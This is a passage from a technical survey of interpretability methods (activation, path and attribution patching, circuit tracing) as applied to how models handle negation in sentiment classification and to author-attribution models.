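If the score changes, the output depends on that part in this comparison. A researcher can patch from an altered text into the original to see what disrupts the output, or from the original into the altered text to see what restores it. The replacement can also be an average over many texts, random noise or zeros. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push the network into states that real texts don't produce. Blanks in an input cause the same problem.

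Patching a part of the model changes everything that depends on it, which can hide the difference between two mechanisms. Path patching changes only what one part passes to another. Transformers allow this because each part's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so a researcher can replace one term of the sum.

On "not good", $h$ is 1, and on "good" it is 0. Patching the 0 into the run on "not good" gives these outputs:

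| What receives the patched value of $h$ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary run) | −1 | −1 |
| Everything that depends on $h$ | 2 | 2 |
| The output only | 2 | 0 |
| $p$ only | no such link | 1 |

Ordinary activation patching of $h$ raises the output by 3 in both networks, so it can't distinguish them. Path patching shows that all 3 points are direct in network A, whereas only 1 is direct in network B and the other 2 pass through $p$.

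In a real model, nobody knows in advance which parts and paths to test. Ferrando and colleagues note that choosing suitable pairs of texts and interpreting the results take a lot of human work. Later parts of a network can also make up for the loss of an earlier one, an effect they call self-repair. The earlier part can then look unimportant for the same reason that each word of the OR filter did under occlusion.

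### Gradients inside the model

So far gradients have looked like the wrong tool for studying mechanism, but researchers use them for exactly that. Testing every part of a large model by activation patching takes at least one run per part. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects at once. If $a$ is the activation of some part and $\delta$ is the difference between its values on the two texts, the exact and estimated effects on a class score $F$ are

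$$\Delta = F(a + \delta) - F(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a F \cdot \delta$$

The estimate is calculated by multiplying the gradient with respect to the activation by the change in the activation. This is gradient times input, applied to an internal activation instead of a token's embedding. According to Ferrando and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the network.

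Gradients of this kind can distinguish networks A and B. On "good", the slope of the output along the direct link from $h$ is −3 in network A and −1 in network B, where the link through $p$ accounts for the other −2. The backward pass already computes these values. Attribution patching can keep them separate, but a token score adds them together. Token scores therefore fail to show mechanism because they score only input tokens, not because they use gradients.

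The estimate can be far off if the slope varies during the change. On "not good" in network B, patching $h$ from 1 to 0 raises the output by 3. But $p$ is at the corner of its ReLU, where standard software uses a slope of 0, so the estimate leaves out the route through $p$ and gives a rise of only 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the main source of error in trained models is also in the later parts of the network. The curvature of the patched part itself had almost no correlation with the curvature of the output, which is what makes the estimate wrong. They measured the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that uses second derivatives, either for the whole change at once or in five smaller steps:

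| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too expensive |

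Here, integrated gradients are computed along the line between the two activations, not from a blank text to the full one. Used this way, this standard saliency method closely estimates the effects of parts of GPT-2. Effects on fact recall are harder to estimate, and for Llama even the best correction leaves an error of almost half the range. For Pythia, a single correction made the estimates much worse because the change in activation was too large for the correction to work.

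Errors of this size can hide important parts of a model. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th before the correction and 12th after it. The estimates are also more reliable for some models than for others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in a model that controls robots and found no significant correlation (0.089).

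Even exact measurements of each internal part's effect may not explain the mechanism correctly, because the parts interact, just as tokens do. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that accurate scores for parts patched one at a time don't guarantee that a group of them will behave as expected when patched together.

### Circuit tracing

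Attribution patching scores the existing parts of a network, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks. The substitute has millions of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city or the need to produce a certain letter.

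For a given text, the method draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how strongly one node affects another. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$. To make these effects linear, the method freezes the attention weights and some scaling factors at their values for that text. The result is again gradient times input, but between two internal features.

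Ameisen and colleagues used the method on a language model that completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". A saliency map could highlight the three words, but it can't show the intermediate step of picking out their first letters.

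Because the attention weights are frozen, the graphs don't explain why an attention head attends to a particular token. For example, in "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph contains arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show what led the head to attend to it. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain the attention weights in terms of features too.

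The features are also an imperfect substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced these blocks in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's for only 50% of the test prompts. They therefore add error terms for each text they study to make up the difference exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these terms are specific to the input, so the match holds only for that text.

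No one can interpret the error terms, and they account for a lot of the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trained an improved set of features and scored its graphs on 100 prompts. About 62% of the influence on the output came from the tokens through the graph, which leaves 38% to the error terms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes a similar problem with sparse feature circuits, a related kind of graph. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

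Even a perfect match on one text wouldn't show that the substitute works like the original, because networks A and B match on every text but use different steps. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example of such a difference in their own graphs. For a prompt about Copenhagen, one set of features formed a chain of seven steps through the layers, while the set they prefer collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the model may use the longer chain.

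The researchers therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. When they made the same change in the substitute and original models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but differed more in the layers after that. A single arrow between nearby features is therefore more trustworthy than a long path from a word to the output, and a researcher who relies on the whole path needs to test it in the original model.

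## Sentiment classifiers: how negation and emphasis are computed

Networks A and B show two possible ways to compute "not good", but nobody trained them. To find out what training produces, researchers have to analyze a network that learned from real reviews. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) does this for recurrent networks, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. Its networks were trained specifically to classify sentiment, whereas most later work on negation examines general language models.

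A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and updates it after each word:

$$h_t = G(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th word, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that word, and $G$ is the update the network learned. The class score for "positive" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, plus a bias.

### A line of stable states

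The main network was a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, trained on Yelp reviews. The same researchers and three colleagues had found earlier that such networks store a running estimate of sentiment as a position along a line in hidden-state space. This line is called a line attractor, and a hidden state on it hardly moves if no more words arrive. Positive words push the state towards one end and negative words push it towards the other, and the class score depends on how far along the line the state is.

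A network that did only this would be an additive model, which adds up one weight per word. But when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the test reviews, the network's accuracy fell by about 4%, almost to the level of an additive model. So most of the network's accuracy comes from the line, and the rest depends on word order.

### A toy language with two modifiers

To isolate the effect of word order, the researchers invented a small language. Its ordinary words have values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". It also has an intensifier, like "extremely", which doubles the value of the next word, and a negator, like "not", which flips the sign of the next four words. They generated random texts of 50 words and trained networks to output the running total. A trained network correctly counted "good" as +1, "extremely good" as +2, and both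 "not good" and "not the the good" as −1.

Ordinary words moved the hidden state along the line, as before. The modifiers pushed it off the line in directions that hardly affect the output, and the network responded differently to new words while the state was off the line. The state returned within one word after "extremely" but stayed off the line for four words after "not", which is as long as the rule for "not" lasts.

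The change in the network's response is a change in its derivatives. Let $J(h)$ be the table of derivatives of the updated state with respect to the next word, when the current state is $h$, and let $w$ be the weights that turn the hidden state into the output. The next word $x$ then changes the output by approximately

$$w^\top J(h)\,x$$

This value is about −1 for "bad" when the network's state is on the line, and about +1 after "not" has pushed the state off it. The approximation averaged 92% of the network's actual response.

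Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested whether these pushes cause emphasis and negation. Removing one particular component of the push from "extremely" stopped the network from doubling the effect of "bad", and removing a pair of components of the push from "not" stopped it from reversing that effect.

They report no token scores, but for a network that follows the toy language perfectly, the scores follow from the rules. With "the" as the baseline word, the Shapley values are:

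| Text | Output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | +1 | "not" +1, "bad" 0 |
| not good | −1 | "not" −1, "good" 0 |
| extremely bad | −2 | "extremely" −0.5, "bad" −1.5 |
| not good awful | +1 | "not" +1, "good" 0, "awful" 0 |

"Not" scores +1 in both "not bad" and "not good awful". In the second phrase, the score combines two changes, because "not" turns "good" into −1 and "awful" into +2. The score doesn't show that "not" flips the sentiment of the next two words. Similarly, the score for "extremely" makes it look like a mildly negative word, but it would score +0.5 in "extremely good".

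These scores also don't show the line or the push, because a network that stored the last four words and looked up in a table how to count each new one would get the same scores.

### Modifiers in real reviews

In real reviews, nobody knows in advance which words act as modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore took the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data and measured how much each one changed $J$, the network's response to whatever comes next. Most words changed it very little, but a few changed it a lot, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Zero" makes sense as a modifier in restaurant reviews, since "zero stars" and "five stars" are opposites.

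Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words and compared their gradients as possible next words before and after the classifier read "not" or "extremely". Like attribution patching, this method applies gradients inside the model. After "extremely", both groups had stronger effects. After "not", the positive words raised the sentiment score less or even lowered it, and the negative words raised it.

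Two dimensions accounted for 96% of the variation in the pushes from all the modifiers, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. On average, a push shrank to about 37% of its size after 2.6 words in one dimension and 4.3 words in the other. At the slower rate, about a tenth of the push is left after ten words. The researchers measured the fading with blank tokens after the modifier, so a full stop or a new clause in a real review might end the effect sooner.

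They then removed these dimensions from the hidden state after every word. The network could no longer distinguish "This movie is awesome" from versions with "not" or "extremely", but it still added up the positive and negative words. Accuracy on the test reviews fell to about its level on shuffled text. Removing random dimensions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the network needs the off-line states to handle modifiers, and that these states aren't just a side effect of how the researchers plotted them.

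Word position also mattered. The network's state was already off the line before the first word, in a place that acts like an intensifier, so early words counted for more. Words near the end also counted for more, because each word's effect starts out large and takes about 50 words to settle. Both effects were small. The network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly when the first was removed, and 20 fewer when the second was removed.

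As a final check, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo put what they had found back into a model that a person can read. The simplest version with separate modifier weights has the form

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_t \big[\beta(x_t) + s_t\,\beta'(x_t)\big]$$

where $b$ is the bias, $\beta(x_t)$ is the word's usual weight, $\beta'(x_t)$ is an extra weight that applies after a modifier, and $s_t$ is the fading influence of the modifiers that came earlier. Their version had three sets of extra weights. The test accuracies were:

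| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per word | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Modifiers rescale each word's usual weight | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| Modifiers switch on separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| Separate weights, plus effects of the beginning and end | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the fullest version recovers 91% of the GRU's advantage over the simple sum. Separate weights work better than rescaled ones, so modifiers do more than multiply the usual values of words like "good" and "brilliant" by the same constant. The IMDB results are less informative about the GRU because it barely beat the simple sum there.

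The LSTM and another gated network handled modifiers in much the same way, but a plain recurrent network never learned to handle them. Transformers need a separate investigation because their layers don't pass one hidden state from word to word.

### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and Pythia represent sentiment. Both are general language models trained to predict the next token, so the researchers had them classify a review by adding a prompt such as "Review Sentiment:" after it and comparing the scores for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word.

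Researchers found that a single direction in a model's activations captures much of a text's sentiment. The direction is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation, and the weighted sum of those numbers is high for positive text and low for negative text. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones. Five methods of finding it gave similar results, even though they used only a few dozen adjectives.

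To test whether the model uses this direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of film-review phrases and swapped only the part of the activations that lies along it. In Pythia, this flipped the output for 53.5% of the pairs when they used a direction optimised for such swaps, compared with 17.4% for the simple difference of averages and 0.6% for a random direction. The researchers acknowledge that the optimised direction might exploit quirks of the model, but the simple one also does far better than a random one.

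Negation changes the activations at the negated word. In "Don't doubt it", the activations at "doubt" represent negative sentiment in GPT-2's first layers and positive sentiment a few layers later. A single score for the token can't show this change. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 such examples, and the sentiment flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of them, depending on how they had identified the direction that represents sentiment. They suspected that feed-forward blocks do much of the flipping, but they didn't trace the steps.

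In the models studied, sentiment travels to the output by two routes. Some attention heads at the end of the text collect it directly from the emotional words. The models also copy sentiment to neutral tokens, such as commas, full stops and repeated nouns, and later heads collect it from there.

The clearest experiment used short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model predicts how one of them feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues patched in activations from a version of the story with the preferences swapped. Patching the phrases that state the preferences, while keeping the original values at the commas, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the phrases containing "loves" and "hates". When they added 22 tokens of irrelevant text after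 each preference, the full stops that ended the phrases had 15% more effect than the phrases themselves.

The same thing happened with real film reviews. The researchers took reviews that contain a comma and that Pythia classified correctly, and removed the sentiment direction at every token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so nearly half of the loss came from tokens that express no sentiment.

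A saliency map can't show this storage, because it scores each token's embedding, not what the model later stores at that token's position. If "hates" affects the output through a comma, input gradients attribute the effect to "hates". The comma might still get a high score if deleting it leaves the model with nowhere convenient to store the sentiment. The map could then highlight both the verb and the comma without showing that the comma carried information supplied by the verb.

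### Where negation takes effect in GPT-2

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied sentiment classification more directly by training a linear probe on GPT-2's final layer to label sentences positive or negative. The probe was 95% accurate. The model and probe together work like a classifier, though Hatua did not retrain GPT-2 itself.

Hatua then patched activations between pairs of sentences, one layer at a time. Swapping a sentiment word had its strongest effect in the first four of GPT-2's twelve layers, at that word's position. Adding "not" or an intensifier usually had its strongest effect in the last layers. On this account, the early layers detect positive and negative words, and the late layers adjust the sentiment of those words to the context.

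The first half of that account is better supported than the second. The probe's input is the final layer, so patching a late layer may replace most of that input, and a large effect there is expected. The description of the data also lists 14 kinds of context while the results mention 15, and one kind is listed as peaking both early and late.

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied individual attention heads and located negation elsewhere. They made 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and found the most influential heads in layers 4 to 6. They measured GPT-2's next-word predictions, not sentiment, so both studies could be right about their respective tasks.

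But their measure is hard to interpret. For a target word $t$, an affirmative text $a$ and its negated version $n$, it is

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive value as a failure to process negation. If $t$ is the affirmative answer, though, negation should produce a positive value, because "Paris" ought to be less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is". Their 100% failure rate on sentences about capitals may therefore mean that GPT-2 responded to "not" every time.

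Switching off the chosen heads raised this measure on the original sentences, while switching off random heads had little effect. This is evidence that the chosen heads affect the prediction, but not that they process negation correctly. On xNot360, a separate set of 360 natural sentence pairs, switching off the chosen heads lowered the measure slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

### Suppressing a concept or building its opposite

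Larger models give clearer results. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the model's scores for two possible next words, one right and one wrong. They considered two ways for a model to get the right answer:

- **Suppression.** The model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians.
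- **Construction.** The model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of "not an amphibian", which promotes other animals, such as mammals.

Adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction more than 95% of the time in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but often not far enough to change the answer. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right word for 95% of the prompts without negation but only 50.5% of those with it, and Mistral-7B chose the right word for 45% of the prompts with negation.

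Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads in the later layers that promote words often found with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not". To switch these heads off, they restricted the affected positions to attending only to themselves and to the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These are the best results among all the starting layers tried for the intervention, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they show that the models contain better information about negation than their answers reflect.

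The model processes negation in earlier layers. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect from the activations at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. Around layer 14, attention heads move information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention there in Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. Switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy because the shortcut heads are there.

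To see what the middle layers contribute, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the attention outputs by the model's final matrix, which shows the words each output would promote or suppress if it skipped the remaining layers. For "not gas", the outputs promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia", they promoted "America". The outputs promoted at least one word related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples, and suppressed a word related to the original concept in just over 30%. They conclude that the models both construct the meaning of the negated phrase and suppress the original concept, but rely more on construction.

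The percentages are a rough guide to the balance, because another language model judged which words were related and a single match among the top ten words in any of nine layers counted. The evidence that middle-layer attention matters is stronger because it comes from interventions.

Token scores could be the same whether a network handles "not" by suppressing one output or by constructing another. Suppose that without "not", both networks give "frog" a score of 4 and "mammal" a score of 1. Adding "not" lowers "frog" to 0 in the suppressing network and raises "mammal" to 5 in the constructing one, so the lead of "mammal" over "frog" goes from −3 to +1 in both. If the two networks also have the same lead when "amphibian" is missing, occlusion and Shapley values for this lead will be the same in both networks for "not" and for "amphibian".

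A user could score "frog" and "mammal" separately to see which score changed. That would show the effect on the output but not the steps before it, since a network could also build a representation of "not an amphibian" and use it to lower "frog". A sentiment classifier with a single score for positive against negative doesn't allow even this check, because weakening "bad" and building something like "good" both raise that score.

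### Routes that bypass the direct link from "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of the balance between the two routes in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They found that even recent commercial models often reply "Madrid" to questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer for the negated one only 48% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 60% of the time.

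In the successful cases traced in open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, the direct attention path from "not" to the end of the prompt had an effect of only 1.3%. Most of the influence went first to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and then from those and other words to the end. A token score for "not" would add up the effects along all these paths.

At the end of the prompt, negation moved the activations in a similar direction whatever the question was. Subtracting that direction brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Yoon and colleagues found three changes in the layers that follow:

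1. Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
2. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
3. Certain units in the feed-forward blocks promote a favourite city, such as "Paris".

The favourite tends to be the same whichever answer the model has to avoid. This explains why models were more likely to repeat an answer when it was also their favourite. They also repeated answers more often when they had been confident in them, because the same weakening left more support for the original answer. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases but only from 38% to 17% in failures.

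This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the alternative depends on the negated concept. But their prompts name the concept the model has to avoid, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires the model to retrieve "Madrid" itself. A model could build "not gas" from two words in the prompt but have no good way to build "not Madrid". "Not bad" is closer to the first case, because the negated word is in the text.

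A model also has to identify which words a negation applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two language models review sentences with worked examples and extracted an internal vector that summarised the task. When this vector was added to a prompt without examples, the models could find the word "not" with 80% to 90% accuracy, but they found the words it governs with only 0% to 50% accuracy. The second task usually requires a longer answer, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that responds to "not" may not have identified the words it governs.

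### From language models to trained classifiers

The language-model results may not apply to a transformer trained to classify reviews. GPT-2, Llama and Gemma let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so in "not bad" only the position of "bad" can combine the two words. BERT and DistilBERT attend in both directions, so they could combine the words at either position. They also have a classification token that collects information about the whole text. Tigges and colleagues compare the role of commas in the models they studied to that of this token, so a BERT classifier may rely less on commas. Fine-tuning can also change the steps of the computation.

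Any transformer classifier that treats "not bad" as praise has to use attention to combine information from the two words, either at one of their own positions or at a third position.

For DistilBERT, Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction but didn't show where the model combines them. To find out, a researcher could start by patching activations between "this movie was not bad" and "this movie was very bad", one layer at a time, at "bad" and at the classification token. If patching "bad" changes the label in an early layer but not in a later one, and the reverse is true for the classification token, the negated meaning probably forms at "bad" and then moves to the classification token. If patching "bad" never changes the label, the model must combine the words somewhere else.

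## Author-attribution models: style, memory and word order

Few readers could pick out the words that mark a sentence as George Eliot's, though most can guess which words in "this movie was not bad" matter to a sentiment classifier. A model trained on her novels may also identify her without using her style, because it may have memorized the sentence. A highlighted word could therefore reflect a habit of the author's, a character's name or part of a memorized line.

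### Naming a novelist from a single sentence

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, trained models to name the author of a passage of 20 to 50 words. They took 81 English novels published between 1839 and 1937, three each by 27 novelists, and split them into sentences. They withheld one novel by each novelist from training. A model that had learned only the characters and setting of particular books would do badly on sentences from those novels.

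The two best models were Flan-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned both to write out the author's name. Each got more than half of the test passages right, compared with 3.7% for random guessing among 27 names. On the withheld novels, they did about 6.5 times as well as chance.

Hicke and Mimno also trained two simpler methods that take only word frequencies as input. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted word frequencies, much as Mosteller and Wallace did for the Federalist papers. Both methods beat chance but did worse than the two large models.

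### Shapley values for rare and common words

To find out which words Flan-T5 XL relied on, Hicke and Mimno computed gradient-based estimates of Shapley values for the words in the test passages, then ranked the words by average and total score. They couldn't do this for Llama-3 because the compressed version they used doesn't expose the necessary internal values.

The two rankings look very different. Rare words and names have the highest averages, including "deronda" and "claypole", from novels by Eliot and Dickens. The highest totals belong to words such as "the", "of" and "and". (The published lists for authorship and for a second task, genre, seem to be swapped. The one labelled "authorship" includes "carmilla" and "poirot", whose books are only in the genre data.)

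Arithmetic explains much of the difference. A word's total score is its average score times the number of times it occurs. If "the" occurs 10,000 times with an average score of 0.01, its total is 100, while a name that occurs five times with an average of 0.8 has a total of 4. Rare words are also more likely to have extreme averages, because a few unusual passages can determine the average. Hicke and Mimno concluded that both rare and common words can matter, and found no further insight in the scores.

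Their verdict on the scores themselves may be too harsh, because both rankings pool all 27 authors. A word that is evidence for Dickens in one passage and for Woolf in another gets a single place in each ranking. Separate rankings for each author, adjusted for word frequency, might have been more useful.

Hicke and Mimno ranked words by the model's attention weights. The words "she" and "her" stood out for female novelists, and "we", "us", "our" and "his" for male ones. These rankings give a more specific clue, but an attention weight measures how much the model reads from a position, not how much the word at that position changes the output. The rankings also don't show whether "she" matters because of who the characters are or because of how the novelist writes about them.

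### Remembered passages

Before fine-tuning, Hicke and Mimno told each model that it had seen the passage in training and asked it who the author was. Llama-3 named the right author for 33% of the passages, and Flan-T5 XL did so for one of the 8,181.

Fine-tuning changed which authors Llama-3 could name. It correctly attributed 88% of the Dickens passages before fine-tuning but only 44% afterwards. Of the 134 passages it still got right, it had attributed 133 to Dickens before fine-tuning. For Marie Corelli, a less famous novelist, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 62%. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65). Hicke and Mimno suggest that the fine-tuned model may name popular authors partly from memory and less popular ones from what it learned in fine-tuning.

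They assume that a model without fine-tuning can name an author only if it has memorised the text, because it is unlikely to have a profile of each author's style. But one of their example sentences mentions Mrs. Sowerberry, a character in *Oliver Twist*, and a model could know that Dickens created her without remembering the sentence. Llama-3 might also have learned something about Dickens's style from the many copies and discussions of his novels online. So the 33% may reflect knowledge of characters and style as well as exact recall.

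Names explained only part of each model's accuracy. When Hicke and Mimno masked proper nouns in passages from the withheld novels, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3% for Llama-3 and 4.0% for Flan-T5 XL.

Token scores can't show whether a model relies on memory or style. The Sowerberry sentence also contains "a dim and dirty lamp". Suppose "dirty" has a high saliency score for Dickens in two models. One might have memorised the sentence and need "dirty" to recognise it, while the other might have learned that Dickens often describes rooms and objects this way. Deleting the word could lower both models' scores for Dickens by the same amount.

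A researcher could distinguish a model that learned Dickens's style from one that memorized the line by putting "dim and dirty" into newly written sentences. The phrase should still count towards Dickens in the first model but have little effect in the second.

### Shuffled and masked sentences

Hicke and Mimno also tested the fine-tuned models on altered sentences from the withheld novels. In one test they shuffled the words, so that the Sowerberry sentence began "way said up dirty the dim". The SVM ignores word order, so shuffling does not affect it. Flan-T5 XL's accuracy on the shuffled sentences fell below the SVM's.

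So Flan-T5 XL does not simply add up evidence from separate words. If it did, shuffling would have left its output unchanged.

It is harder to say how much word order reveals about an author. Changing the order, like deleting words, may lower accuracy partly because the input is unusual, and not only because it loses information about the author's habits.

The SVM's result strengthens this objection. The shuffled sentences still contain all the evidence that the SVM uses, so if Flan-T5 XL had lost only the evidence in word order, its performance should have fallen to about the SVM's level. It fell below that level, which suggests that the strange input also stopped the model from using the words properly.

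A researcher could measure the two effects separately by fine-tuning and testing a second copy of the model on shuffled sentences. Because this copy would have been trained on shuffled sentences, any shortfall from the original's performance on normal text would be a better estimate of what word order contributes.

In another test, Hicke and Mimno masked all the stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "she". Accuracy fell sharply, as Mosteller and Wallace's work would suggest. But when Hicke and Mimno instead masked the same number of randomly chosen words, accuracy was even lower, by about 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL. They conclude that the models rely on less common words at least as much as on stop words.

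This is reasonable for Llama-3, though it may use the rarer words to recognise text it has memorised. For Flan-T5 XL, a 0.5% difference in a single run is too small to show which kind of word matters more. A random selection also includes many stop words, so the test doesn't directly compare common words with rare ones.

The number of masked words affected accuracy more than their grammatical type did. When Hicke and Mimno masked one type of stop word at a time, such as prepositions or verbs, accuracy on the author task fell as the number of masked words rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Masking pronouns had the largest effect on Flan-T5 XL. Removing punctuation or capital letters slightly reduced both models' accuracy.

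### The same word in different contexts

Two novelists can use a word equally often but in different ways. To measure these differences, Hicke and Mimno ran the training passages through Flan-T5 XL without fine-tuning. They recorded the numbers representing each word, which depend on the surrounding words, in the last four layers of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. They then averaged these numbers over all of an author's uses of a word to get a profile of how that author uses it.

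Hicke and Mimno then compared each author's profiles with the average for all authors. The fine-tuned model was better at recognising authors whose usage was less like the average (a correlation of −0.57 between similarity and accuracy). It also did better when an author's test and training passages used words in the same way (a correlation of 0.66).

These correlations suggest that the model's success depends partly on how authors use words. But the first measure mixes usage with vocabulary, because it assigns zero similarity to any word the author never used. Suppose the novels contain 20,000 different words, and two authors use their own words in an equally ordinary way, with an average similarity of 0.9. If the first author uses 8,000 of the words and the second uses 5,000, the first scores 0.9 × 8,000/20,000 = 0.36 and the second scores 0.225, so the second looks more distinctive just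 for using fewer words.

The correlations also cover only 27 authors, and the profiles come from the model before fine-tuning. They show that the information was available to the fine-tuned model, but not that the model used it.

### Two ways to compare passages

A model that chooses from a fixed list of names can't identify anyone outside the list. Many newer models instead take two passages and score how likely it is that the same person wrote both. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies several such models that differ mainly in their scoring formula.

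All the models were fine-tuned from the same transformer, ModernBERT-base, with the same loss on the same academic papers. Each training example contains a passage, a second passage from a different paper by the same group of authors, and passages by other groups. The model learns to score the matching pair higher than the mismatched ones. The test includes false matches from the same academic field, which makes topic a poor clue.

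The transformer turns each passage into a list of vectors, one for each token. Let $h^a_i$ be the final-layer vectors of the first passage and $h^p_j$ those of the second. The simplest scorer averages the vectors of each passage and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \cos(\bar h^a, \bar h^p)$$

The other main scorer, called late interaction, matches tokens one by one. For each vector in the first passage, it finds the most similar vector in the second, and then adds up the similarities:

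$$s_{\text{match}} = \sum_i \max_j \cos(h^a_i, h^p_j)$$

Averaging can hide differences that matching reveals. Suppose the first passage has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). One candidate has the same two vectors, and another has (0.71, 0.71) twice. The averages of all three passages point in the same direction, so averaging gives both candidates a perfect score of 1. Matching gives the first candidate 1 + 1 = 2 and the second about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42.

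The choice of scorer made a large difference. Recall@20, the share of true matches that a model ranked in its top 20, was 0.121 with averaging and 0.485 with matching. A third scorer, which averages neighbouring pairs of tokens before matching them, reached 0.497. E5, a general text-search model that Kulumba and colleagues did not train on authorship, reached 0.167 with averaging, higher than the averaging model they did train.

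#### Gradients for each scorer

Kulumba and colleagues think the scorers train the transformer differently because their gradients differ. With averaging, the gradient for the $j$-th vector of a first passage with $m$ tokens is

$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{mean}}}{\partial h^a_j} = \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\partial \cos(\bar h^a, \bar h^p)}{\partial \bar h^a}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $j$, so every vector in the passage gets the same gradient. With matching, a vector in the second passage gets a gradient only from the vectors that chose it as their best match:

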